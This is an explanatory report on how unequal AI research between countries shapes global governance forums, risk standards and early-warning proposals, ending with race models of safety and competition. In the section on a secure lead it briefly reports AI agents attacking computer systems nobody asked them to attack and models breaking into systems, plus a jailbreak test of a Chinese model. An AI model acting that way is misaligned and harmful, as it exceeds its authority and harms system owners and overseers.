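# Gaps in AI research between countries, and the proposals for shared risk standards and early warning

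## Where countries discuss AI risk, and why unequal research matters there

A few companies, mostly in the United States and China, build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, but people nearly everywhere use them or are affected by them. The difference between countries in AI research and development is called the research gap, or R&D asymmetry. It covers research inputs, such as money, chips and trained people, and outputs, which are papers, models and the models' abilities. Since 2023, governments have discussed the risks of AI at the United Nations, at a series of summits and in several smaller groups, though few of their countries produce the technology.

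Computing power gives an idea of how uneven production is. The United States has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has roughly 15%, according to figures from the UN's scientific panel on AI cited in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). All other countries share the remaining 10% or so.

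Countries are exposed to AI risks whether or not they do much AI research. A fraudster in one country can use a model running on servers in a second to rob people in a third. Companies in Nairobi and Lima may build their customer service on the same model, rented from California, and a flaw in that model then reaches both cities, and everywhere else with companies that rent it, on the same day.

International rules for advanced AI need the consent of both the few countries that build it and the many that do not. No world legislature exists to impose them, and a treaty generally binds only the states that accept it. If a hundred countries without advanced AI companies signed a strict treaty on training dangerous models, it would not restrict the companies that train them as long as the United States and China stayed out. If the United States and China instead made an agreement between themselves,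 their companies would have to comply, but copies of models already in circulation would keep running on computers in other countries. Only the authorities in those countries can investigate or punish anyone there, and they would have had no part in writing the rules.

Unequal research also means that governments negotiate with unequal knowledge. Tanner and colleagues report that a US executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary framework under which developers give the federal government up to 30 days' access to certain frontier models before release. A government with no such developer under its jurisdiction mostly learns about a new model when the public does, and must trust much of what the developer says about its dangers. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* quotes from a summary by the diplomats who chaired the UN's first global meeting on AI governance.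 They wrote that divides in computing power, data and skills "continue to shape which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI".

### Terms

*Frontier AI* means the most capable AI models at a given time and the systems that people build on them. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the World Internet Conference, an international organisation in Beijing, uses a definition of this kind. The definition includes AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little human involvement, and robots that run on frontier models. It sets no threshold for a model's size or its training compute, the amount of calculation used to make it. Under the European Union's AI Act of 2024, by contrast, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ calculations. A numerical threshold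 is easy to apply but soon becomes outdated. Defining frontier AI by capability avoids this problem, but somebody has to test a model to see whether it qualifies, and few countries have the staff and equipment for that.

*Deployment* means putting an AI system into use, either inside the company that built it or with the public. The difference matters to other countries because a company can use a model internally for months, to write its software or run its experiments, before anyone abroad knows it exists.

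An *open-weight model* is one that anyone can download and run because its trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, are public. With a closed model, users send requests to the developer's servers, so the developer can watch for misuse, block a customer or withdraw the model. The developer can do none of this once people have downloaded an open-weight model to their own computers. Even a country with little research of its own can adapt such a model and run it without asking anyone's permission.

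Standards, laws and treaties differ in whom they bind. A *standard* is an agreed document on how to do something, such as test a model or record an accident. Companies follow it voluntarily unless a law or contract requires it. A *law* binds people and companies within a state's jurisdiction, which can include foreign companies that sell there, as under the AI Act. The state that made it can also change it alone. Tanner and colleagues note that in 2026 the EU postponed the Act's obligations for high-risk systems by 16 months.

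A *treaty* binds only states that consent to it. A government normally signs the text first and ratifies it later, often after a vote in its legislature, and the treaty enters into force when enough states have ratified it. The declarations and resolutions that governments adopt at international meetings carry the least legal weight. They create no legal duties for the states that endorse them, though other governments can later cite the text against a signatory. Most of what countries have agreed about AI risk so far is in declarations and resolutions.

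### The forums and what they can decide

The United Nations has 193 member states and is the only forum where all of them have a seat by right. On 26 August 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*, without a vote. The resolution set up two bodies for AI.

One of the two is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting of up to two days. Governments attend alongside companies, universities and civil-society groups, but nobody may attend in a purely personal capacity, according to Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*. The resolution describes the Dialogue as a platform for discussion and gives it no power to make rules. Its two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, write a summary. The co-chairs of the second Dialogue, due in New York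 in May 2027, must also consult governments and look for "common understandings" on priorities. These understandings feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact, the UN's 2024 agreement on digital cooperation. During that review, the General Assembly may decide whether the Dialogue continues.

The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The co-chairs' summary lists delegations from 163 countries, more than 3,000 participants and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives more than 170 countries and over 4,200 participants. At an event that the Global Network Initiative wrote up, co-chair Rein Tammsaar of Estonia spoke of over 100 countries and 2,200 participants. The co-chairs' summary is the official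 record, so its figures are the best to use.

The other body is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The General Assembly appoints its 40 members for three years from a list the Secretary-General recommends, and they serve as individuals, not as government delegates. Each year the Panel reviews existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects and writes one summary report, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" under the resolution. It may also write briefs on particular themes. The resolution gives it no right to enter laboratories or demand data from companies, so it depends on what others have published or choose to share.

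No more than two of the Panel's 40 members may have the same nationality, so the United States and China, which together have about nine tenths of the leading computing power, can fill at most four seats. The Panel is therefore far more representative of the world's governments than of the world's AI research. This was presumably intended, since the resolution asks for balance between regions and for members from countries at different levels of technological development.

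A separate series of summits began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI. Later summits were held in Seoul in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026. The host decides whom to invite and leads the drafting of a declaration, and a government that dislikes the result can decline to sign, as the United States and the United Kingdom did in Paris. Companies have also made promises at the summits, such as the voluntary commitments on frontier safety that 16 of them made in Seoul.

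The G7 is a group of seven rich democracies (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States), and the EU takes part in it. Its leaders issue joint declarations, which have no legal force. In 2023 the group started the Hiroshima AI Process, which produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Companies report on how they follow the code. Officials updated the reporting framework in May 2026, but Tanner and colleagues observe that the texts leaders adopted at their summit in Évian a month later did not mention the process. France invited India, Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt to Évian as partner countries, along with executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral AI and Salesforce.

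The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of about forty mostly wealthy countries, hosts the Hiroshima reports and adopted a Recommendation on AI in 2019, which it revised in 2024. The Recommendation is not binding, but lawmakers have borrowed from it. For example, the definition of an AI system in the EU's AI Act closely follows the OECD's. China belongs to neither the G7 nor the OECD.

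China also does not belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which connects government institutes that test AI models. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. They founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, according to the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). The network took its current name at a meeting in San Diego, after which the UK became coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

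The Network agrees on evaluation methods. It completed its first guidance document in 2026. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) outlines the guidance, which covers how to choose a benchmark, keep two evaluations comparable, and get the best performance a model is capable of. The guidance is for outside evaluators and does not require any company to submit to a test.

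China's main forum is the World AI Conference, an annual event in Shanghai that combines a trade fair with diplomacy. The 2026 conference drew official representatives from 102 countries and international organisations, according to the Shanghai government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026). At the 2025 conference, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Twenty-nine countries signed the agreement to create it on 16 July 2026, the day before the 2026 conference opened, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

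By August, membership had grown to 37. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) lists 16 members in Asia (including Russia), 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. The members include Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and South Africa, but no G7 or EU country.

WAICO is based on a treaty, unlike the Global Dialogue, the summits and the testing network. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 European states, opened an earlier AI treaty, a convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, for signature in September 2024. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, examines the WAICO agreement article by article. Any state may join if WAICO's Council approves. The Council, which is served by a Secretariat, decides by consensus or, if every effort at consensus fails,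 by two thirds of the members present and voting. WAICO's work is limited to civilian uses. Its functions include matching countries that need AI with countries that supply it, building capacity, and coordinating development strategies, governance rules and technical standards.

The agreement enters into force once three states have ratified it. The standing committee of China's legislature voted to ratify it on 6 November 2026, according to *Roundup* (2026) from Xinhua, the state news agency. Three days later, the foreign ministry said that China was the first to ratify and that there were 38 founding members, as 曹 and 孙 reported in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (2026).

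How far WAICO could bind its members is unclear. Magliveras thinks it might one day adopt legally binding principles on AI. The Chinese account at the time of the signing, Xinhua's *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (2026), instead describes a platform for exchange and cooperation that will put no unnecessary constraints on any country's AI development. For now, Xinhua's description fits better, because none of the functions Magliveras lists would let the organisation inspect a laboratory or hold back a model.

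Resolution 79/325 and the WAICO agreement both exclude military AI, so countries discuss it elsewhere. The first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) took place in The Hague in 2023, followed by summits in Seoul in 2024 and A Coruña, Spain, in 2026. Governments that attend may endorse a non-binding document. Chinese military research associations organise the Beijing Xiangshan Forum, where defence officials, officers and scholars from many countries give speeches and debate but do not negotiate agreements.

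Membership of these groups overlaps, so countries do not fall neatly into two camps. Kenya belongs to the testing network with the United States and Britain, and it also signed the WAICO agreement. Kazakhstan signed that agreement too, within weeks of joining Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths. But the two countries that matter most for frontier research meet only in the wider forums, such as the UN and the summits, whose texts either country can ignore without breaking any law.

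### Three proposals

Three proposals address how countries so unequal in research might manage risks that they share.

*Shared risk standards* are agreed documents on how to name, measure, manage or limit AI risks that several countries would adopt or make compatible with their own standards. They could be voluntary, or governments could write them into law. They could cover how to test a model, how to word an accident report, or what level of dangerous ability requires a developer to add safeguards or stop.

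An *international early-warning system* would be a standing arrangement to collect and assess signs of danger from AI systems, and to alert those who can act before the harm spreads. The signs might come from test results, accidents, or near misses.

*Putting research and innovation ahead of rapid deployment* means that governments and companies would give priority to understanding and improving AI systems over putting them quickly into wide use, whether inside a company or among the public.

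## What the research gap is and how large it is

The "AI divide" between countries, often described as a single gap, has at least three parts. One is the research gap. Another is the *adoption gap*, the difference in how much people use AI, whoever built it. The third is the *governance-capacity gap*, the difference in countries' ability to test AI systems, apply rules to them and respond when something goes wrong. The remedies also differ. Cheap internet access helps people use AI but doesn't enable a country to train models, and a government can hire good inspectors without owning advanced chips.

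A country's use of AI can differ greatly from its role in AI research. Norway is well ahead of the United States in use but very far behind it in research. In March 2026, 48.6% of working-age Norwegians used AI, a share that only the United Arab Emirates and Singapore clearly exceeded in Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026). Yet Norway built none of the notable models of 2025 listed in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI. All of Europe had two, one French and one British. The Emirates is a less clear example than Norway because a state institute in Abu Dhabi trains its own models, called Falcon.

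India's research gap is mostly a shortage of chips and money. The country has 50,460 AI authors and inventors, more than any country but the United States in a dataset that leaves out China, and it published slightly more AI papers than the United States in 2024. But it has 153 data centres, compared with 5,427 in the United States, and its AI companies raised $4.1 billion in 2025, compared with $285.9 billion for US companies. India also had the dataset's largest net loss of AI researchers to other countries. Training more researchers would therefore do little by itself, and many of them might leave.

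### Money

The United States has its largest lead in private investment. Its companies received 83% of the $344.7 billion invested privately in AI worldwide in 2025, according to Stanford HAI. Chinese companies raised $12.4 billion, British ones $5.9 billion and French ones $4.4 billion. The figures cover deals such as venture capital and private equity for AI companies that have raised more than $1.5 million since 2013.

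Private investment figures leave out most of the Chinese state's money. China's "government guidance funds", which officials set up both to make a profit and to serve policy, put an estimated $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023. That is more than the $131.8 billion that Chinese AI companies have raised privately since 2013. Counting both cuts the American lead since 2013 from 5.7 times China's total to about 2.4 times, though the years do not match exactly and some deals may appear in both totals. Adding US public money changes the comparison little, because the federal government spent about $20.4 billion on AI contracts and grants from 2013 to 2024, according to Stanford HAI.

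The figures also leave out what large companies spend from their own profits. Google alone had capital expenditure of more than $150 billion in 2025, over twelve times what Chinese AI companies raised privately. Most companies spending on this scale are American, so the figures understate the US lead.

Investment is a loose measure of research, since it also pays for sales staff, rent and the chips that serve customers. A few deals can also move the total. OpenAI's $40 billion funding round in 2025 was more than three times China's investment total for the year.

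UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, found that 100 firms do about 40% of the world's corporate research and development, a figure often cited in these debates. It covers every industry, including cars and medicines, so it shows how concentrated corporate research is in general, not how concentrated AI research is.

### Computing power

The UN panel estimates that the United States has 75% of supercomputing power and China 15%, based on public information. Chinese owners have reasons not to disclose their machines while the United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China. The figures also record where machines are, and their users may be elsewhere. For example, a laboratory in Brazil with enough money can rent chips in Virginia.

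Stanford HAI estimates that the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025 was equivalent to 17.1 million H100s, which are widely used AI chips from the American company Nvidia. Capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, a country that bought no new chips for a year would lose more than two thirds of its share of the total.

Those 17.1 million cannot be broken down by country because the estimate is based on chip designers' sales. It does show that Nvidia designed over 60% of the capacity. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, so even the United States depends on another country for these chips, although TSMC began production at an American site in 2025.

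Counting data centres is easier but misleading, because a small server hall counts the same as a campus that uses as much electricity as a city. The United States has 5,427 data centres, Germany 529, the United Kingdom 523 and China 449, but this does not mean that Germany has more AI computing power than China.

### People

The United States has 220,520 identified AI authors and inventors, India 50,460, Germany 48,520 and the United Kingdom 34,370. Stanford HAI based these figures on data from Zeki, a company that finds people through their papers, datasets and models. The data do not cover China, the largest producer of AI papers, so they don't show which country has the most researchers. They probably also miss people at companies that have stopped publishing. Switzerland and Singapore have the most authors and inventors relative to population, about 110 per 100,000 inhabitants each, compared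 with 65 in the United States.

The number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, and by 80% in the last year alone. More still arrive than leave, but the net gain fell from a peak of 324.6 in 2022 to 26.0 in 2025. India's net loss was 16.9 and Canada's was 7.1. These figures are 12-month rolling averages, apparently of monthly moves. If so, the United States gained only about 300 people over the year. The change is sharp but small compared with the 220,520 already there, so if it continues, it will take years to show in the total.

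### Models and the lag behind the frontier

Models are the most direct result of AI research. In 2025, US institutions released 50 notable models, Chinese ones 30 and South Korean ones five. France, the United Kingdom, Canada and Hong Kong had one each. These counts are from Stanford HAI, which used a list compiled by the research organisation Epoch AI. Epoch AI's staff choose models by hand if they advanced the state of the art, are historically important or are heavily cited. A model counts towards a country's total if at least one of its authors works at an institution there, so some models are counted more than once.

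The list is incomplete, and it counts a small, clever model the same as the most capable system in the world. Counting by model also obscures how few organisations are involved. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba together released 42 of the year's 95 notable models, while universities working alone released one. The American research lead is largely the lead of a few companies in California, and other American states have little more frontier research than Norway does.

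The gap between the United States and China is much smaller when measured by what their best models can do. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 briefly matched the top American model in February 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026). In March 2026, the best American model, from Anthropic, led the best Chinese one by 2.7%. This percentage is hard to interpret because two models can score similarly on a test even when only one of them can do some difficult and valuable job.

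The gap is easier to understand when measured in time. Epoch AI estimated around the beginning of 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average since 2023. A few months earlier, it had estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best models of any kind by about three months on average. The second lag is shorter partly because it includes American open-weight models, such as Meta's, which were among the best for much of that time. Both averages predate most of 2026, so they indicate the usual lag rather than the current one.

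Measuring the gap in months also has limits. Seven months is a larger difference in ability when models are improving quickly than when they are improving slowly. Outsiders can also only compare models they can use, so if American companies keep strong models to themselves for longer than Chinese companies do, the true lag is longer than the measured one.

### Papers and patents

China publishes the most AI research. Its institutions contributed to 17.8% of the world's AI papers in 2024, compared with 11.1% for Europe, 7.6% for India and 7.3% for the United States. China also leads in citations, with 20.6% to Europe's 19.5% and the United States' 12.6%. The United States still leads among the year's 100 most-cited papers, with 46 to China's 41, but its lead was larger in 2021, at 64 to 33. Sub-Saharan Africa's share of all AI papers was 0.8%, and Latin America and the Caribbean's was 1.2%.

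Stanford HAI calculated these shares from the English-language papers in OpenAlex, an open database of scholarly work. OpenAlex lists no country for 39% of those papers, so India's narrow lead over the United States is unreliable.

A more serious problem is that the companies doing frontier research are publishing less of it. Industry had 19 of the 100 most-cited papers in 2022 and six in 2024, while its share of notable models rose above 90%. Papers therefore increasingly reflect university research rather than frontier research, which makes China's lead in papers consistent with America's lead in models.

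Patent counts exaggerate China's position further. China accounted for 74.2% of the AI patents granted worldwide in 2024 and the United States for 12.1%. But American patents receive 52% of the citations that later patents make to AI patents, and Chinese patents receive 30%. About 44% of Chinese AI patents remain uncited, compared with 19% of American ones. This does not prove that American patents are better, because citation habits differ between countries and inventors mostly cite patents from their own country. Patent law also varies between countries, and a company that finds a better way to train models may well keep it secret instead of patenting it.

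The table shows how five countries rank on different measures. The figures are from Stanford HAI, except India's patent rate, which is calculated from its patent total and population. A dash means the index has no separate figure for that country.

| Measure | United States | China | India | South Korea | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private AI investment, 2025 ($ billion) | 285.9 | 12.4 | 4.1 | 1.8 | 5.9 |
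| Notable models, 2025 | 50 | 30 | – | 5 | 1 |
| Share of AI papers, 2024 | 7.3% | 17.8% | 7.6% | – | – |
| AI patents granted per 100,000 people, 2024 | 4.7 | 7.0 | 0.04 | 14.3 | 0.6 |
| AI authors and inventors, 2025 | 220,520 | – | 50,460 | 5,960 | 34,370 |
| Working-age people using AI, late 2025 | 28.3% | under 26.5% | under 26.5% | 30.7% | 38.9% |

South Korea ranks last of the five for investment, first for patents per person and third for models. A government can usually find a measure that ranks it near the top, or one that ranks it near the bottom if it is seeking help. For questions about dangerous capabilities, the most useful measures are computing power and the abilities of the best models, because they bear most directly on who could next build a system with those capabilities. On both measures, the United States is first, China is second and all other countries are far behind.

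### How much people use AI

Microsoft publishes the most detailed comparison of AI use, and its latest edition covers 147 economies. It estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product in a given period, mainly from usage data from its own software, adjusted for device and internet access in each country. In the second quarter of 2026, the world figure was 18.8%. The share was 28.8% in the "Global North", roughly the richer countries, and 16.2% in the "Global South", as 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026) reported. The United States ranked 21st, with 33.0%. The United Arab Emirates led with 73.3%, according to a September 2026 report on the Thai news site RYT9.

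The levels of AI use are uncertain. Surveys that Stanford HAI cites found that 56% of American adults were using generative AI by early 2026, about twice Microsoft's estimate for late 2025. Comparisons between countries may be more reliable if Microsoft's method misses a similar share of users everywhere, but that assumption is quite uncertain for places where most people go online only by phone. Neither source measures how much people benefit from using AI, so someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe once counts the same as a programmer who works with AI all day.

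Income explains much of the difference, though the United Arab Emirates and Singapore use far more AI than expected for their incomes, and the United States uses less. Language also matters. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* found lower use in countries such as Malawi and Laos, where most people speak languages with little digital text, even after allowing for income and internet access. It also estimated that nearly four billion people lack the electricity, connectivity or computing needed to use AI.

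### Whether governments can test, regulate and respond

Governance capacity is the hardest of the three to measure. The broadest recent attempt is in the World Internet Conference report of November 2026, in which Qiao and colleagues assessed how prepared 24 countries were for the risks of frontier AI. They used public evidence available up to 31 August 2026 and looked at six areas: institutions, technical safety and evaluation, verification, monitoring and response, accountability, and international coordination.

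The six areas contain 22 indicators, each based on several yes-or-no facts, 130 in all. Researchers looked for evidence of each fact and gave each country one of five grades per indicator. For adversarial testing, for example, a country gets the top grade if its institutions have published results from trying to break specific models and from testing whole systems, and if it has arrangements for assessing systems before release. The report treats the top two grades as a sign of "relatively stable arrangements".

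Countries did best on drafting standards, taking part in international bodies and monitoring risks. About two thirds had relatively stable arrangements for monitoring, but only about 40% had them for responding to incidents and recovering from them. About a quarter had them for reporting incidents and near misses (events in which an AI system almost caused harm), and fewer than 30% had them for notifying other countries of risks or holding joint exercises.

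The 13 high-income countries were clearly better prepared than the rest. The eight upper-middle-income countries, which include China, Brazil and South Africa, were about as well prepared overall as the three poorer ones, Egypt, Ethiopia and India. The poorer group was weakest in technical safety and evaluation, and in accountability.

Three countries cannot represent the poorer half of the world, particularly when one of them is India. They have only 12 grades between them in an area with four indicators, so changing one grade moves the group's result by about eight percentage points. The 24 countries were also chosen partly because public information on them was available. Governments that publish little are probably less prepared on average, so the 24 are likely to look better than the world as a whole.

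The assessment records what countries have published and done, but does not test how well any of it works. Some indicators require evidence of action, such as an enforcement decision or an exercise, rather than just a law. Even then, a careless investigation counts as a "yes" just as a competent one does. The researchers entered "no" when they found no evidence, although they acknowledge that the arrangement might still exist. EU law counts for France, Germany and Italy, which raises the scores of three of the high-income countries.

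Most of the writing group work at institutions in China, and one of the three co-leads works at Cambridge. The report assesses both China and the UK. It gives no overall country scores or rankings, which reduces the temptation for members to favour their own countries but also prevents readers from checking for such bias.

Several of the indicators also partly measure the research gap. A country gains credit when its own institutions publish tests of specific models, when its companies issue transparency reports, or when foreigners use its safety benchmarks. A country with no AI companies can hardly earn some of this credit, however capable its regulators are. The gap between rich and poor countries in their ability to govern AI may therefore be somewhat smaller than the grades suggest, though few people who work on this would doubt that it is large.

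### Whether the gaps are widening

The investment gap is widening quickly. Private AI investment rose by 160% in the United States in 2025, by 32% in China and by 7% in Europe. American companies raised about 12 times as much as Chinese ones in 2024 and 23 times as much in 2025. Meanwhile, the gap between American and Chinese results has narrowed, in both highly cited papers and the abilities of released models. Chinese developers have evidently achieved a great deal with less private money, helped by state funds, a large number of researchers and work published by others.

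Nothing comparable has happened elsewhere. Europe had more private AI investment than China ($20.9 billion) but produced two notable models in 2025, compared with China's 30. The research gap appears to be narrowing between the United States and China and widening between them and almost every other country.

AI use is growing nearly everywhere, and the gap between North and South has widened in percentage points but barely changed as a ratio. In late 2025, use was 24.7% in the North and 14.1% in the South, according to Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026), a difference of 10.6 percentage points. By the second quarter of 2026, the difference was 12.6 points. The North's share was about 1.8 times the South's at both dates, and in the latest quarter use grew slightly faster in the South in proportional terms. If use in the South kept growing by 0.8 points a quarter, as it did in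 that quarter, it would take about four years to reach the North's current level.

We can't yet identify a trend in governance capacity because the 2026 assessment was the first in its series. Repeating it with the same countries and criteria would be more informative than adding indicators.

### What open-weight models change

Open-weight models should help most with using AI. A company in Lagos can run one without paying a foreign developer for each request, train it further on Yoruba or Hausa text, and keep its customers' data in Nigeria. The company still needs electricity, engineers and chips, and the largest open-weight models need several expensive chips to run. Free weights don't help people who lack an internet connection or a device.

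Open weights also help with some kinds of research. A university that has the weights can look inside a model, change it and study how it fails, which a developer's paid service rarely allows. A government institute can test the model without asking for access, so open weights narrow the governance gap a little. Work of this kind has already spread. Stanford HAI found that, among AI projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that have attracted at least some interest, the American share fell from nearly 80% in 2011 to 32% in 2025, and countries outside the United States, Europe, China and India now have 28%.

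Downloading a model does not give a country the ability to build the next one. The weights are the end product of training, and they reveal little about the data, failed experiments and engineering behind them. Of the 95 notable models of 2025, 80 came without their training code, and only four had fully open-source code. A few developers release almost everything, as the American non-profit Ai2 did with Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, which matches xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters. Such releases pass on much more knowledge than weights alone, but others still need the computers to repeat the work.

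Open-weight models can close a good part of the adoption gap, and they narrow the research gap in what people can study and adapt, but they barely change the gap in frontier development. A country that relies on them also depends on decisions made elsewhere. If Alibaba and DeepSeek stopped publishing weights, everyone who had built on their models would keep the last published version, which would fall further behind as new models came out.

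## Whether a research gap makes AI development safer or more dangerous

The United States leads China in frontier AI by some months, and people disagree about whether a larger lead would make the technology safer. Some argue that a developer far ahead of its rivals can take the time to be careful. Others argue that a large lead frightens the countries behind, makes them dependent on the leader and pushes everyone to hurry.

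The argument for a secure lead is that testing a model and fixing its faults takes time, and a developer that expects a rival to overtake it will be tempted to skip some of that work. A developer two years ahead can do all of it and still release first. A wider gap therefore makes disaster less likely if the leader spends its spare time on safety and is more careful than its followers.

The opposing argument is that a gap makes AI development more dangerous. No world authority protects a country from a stronger rival, and the follower can't be sure what the leader will do with its advantage. The follower may also rely on chips or models that the leader can withdraw. It therefore has reason to catch up quickly and to save time wherever it can, including on safety, and the leader hurries too when it sees the follower catching up.

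### The evidence for a secure lead

The fullest recent case for a lead is *2028* (2026), by Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models. Anthropic thinks tighter controls on chips and copying could give the United States a lead of 12 to 24 months. It warns that a close race would push American and Chinese companies to release models sooner, and would make governments reluctant to regulate. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it would gain commercially from the policies it recommends.

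Some evidence suggests that the leading country is more careful. Anthropic notes that only three of 13 top Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. In a US government test using a common method of getting round safeguards, one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models.

It is less clear that a leading country would spend its spare time on safety. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes how a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Anthropic, which Amodei runs, has disclosed four break-ins by its own models, and all of these incidents happened while the United States was ahead.

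One reason may be that American companies are also racing each other. Ferguson (2026), a historian at Stanford's Hoover Institution, describes two AI races, one among a few companies and one between two superpowers. Even a two-year American lead over China would not give OpenAI a secure lead over Google. Amodei's plan therefore includes an agreement among companies in democratic countries to limit the pace of progress. Parts of that agreement would need government support.

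### A model of the race

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Its score is c − s, so a team can go faster by taking fewer precautions. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

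A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the team's *enmity*, or how much it minds the rival winning. At e = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers the rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower has two options:

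- It can stay behind. The leader's AI works with probability s, so the follower can expect s(1 − e).
- It can win by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ. It can then expect almost s − Δ.

Winning this way pays only if s − Δ > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e. The leader wants as much safety as it can have without giving the follower a reason to undercut it, so it chooses

s = min(1, Δ/e).

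Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula, without the intermediate algebra. Some lower safety levels, down to Δ, are also stable. But if both teams start out safe and cut precautions step by step, they reach Δ/e first and stop there.

In the model, a team with a larger lead chooses more safety, which is the argument for a secure lead. If enmity between the teams is e = 0.5 and the leader is ahead by Δ = 0.1, it chooses a safety level of s = 0.2, and the risk of disaster is 80%. Increasing the lead to 0.4 raises the chosen safety level to 0.8 and lowers the risk to 20%.

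The argument could fail because safety in the formula depends on the ratio of the lead to enmity. Keeping the lead at 0.1 and reducing enmity from 0.5 to 0.125 also brings the risk down to 20%. If the lead grew from 0.1 to 0.4 but frightened the rival so much that enmity rose to 1 on both sides, the risk would fall only to 60%. If enmity grew in the same proportion as the lead, the risk would not fall at all.

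The model measures a lead in units of safety, so a lead of 0.4 equals the speed a team gains by lowering its safety level by 0.4. To convert a lead of seven months into a value of Δ, we need to know how much time precautions take. Seven months is a very large lead if thorough testing takes three weeks, but a small one if making a system safe takes five years.

Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the average risk when capabilities are random, for different numbers of teams and different amounts of information available to them. The table shows the results of their formulas for teams with enmity 0.5 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 0.5.

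| What each team knows | Risk with two teams | Risk with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No team's capability, including its own | 50% | 80% |
| Only its own capability | 78% | 86% |
| Every team's capability | 67% | 83% |

In every row, risk is higher with five teams. But when teams know only their own capabilities, extra teams can reduce risk if capability matters much more than corner-cutting, because a weak team is then less likely to win. In a later model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2026), which *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises, splitting an industry among more firms shifts its resources towards speed.

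In the model, risk is lowest when nobody knows anyone's capability, because a team can't react to a close rival it doesn't know about. This seems to count against publishing test results, but the result assumes that each team chooses its safety level once and never responds to what the others do.

### What changes with different assumptions

In the model, the race has one winner, and only the safety of the winner's system matters. Real companies release one system after another, and a follower's system can also cause harm, especially if it is an open-weight model whose safeguards users can remove. A leading American company's caution does not make a Chinese follower careful, and the same is true if the Chinese company leads.

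*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) gives some idea of how followers behave. Paired participants repeatedly chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps but raised their own chance of a setback. Players who were behind tended to choose unsafe development more often than players who were ahead, and players were more likely to choose it if their opponent had just done so.

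The effect of the opponent's choice was fairly robust, but the effect of race position was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. Both analyses were exploratory, because the researchers' preregistered hypotheses had failed. The setback also hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas a serious AI disaster could hurt everyone.

A fixed lead is another unrealistic assumption, because a leader that stops to work on safety uses up its lead. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) modelled two firms that can change speed at any time, while safety research advances at a constant rate below the firms' maximum speed. In their model, disaster becomes possible whenever the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research.

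If two equally advanced firms both develop AI at full speed, their profits grow at a rate k. If they advance only as fast as safety research, which moves at a fraction g of full speed, their profits grow at gk, but they avoid the risk of disaster. If the yearly risk from racing is constant, both firms prefer the slower pace when that risk exceeds (1 − g)k. For example, if safety research moves at half of full speed and racing would increase profits by 20% a year, the risk must exceed 10% a year for both firms to prefer the slower pace.

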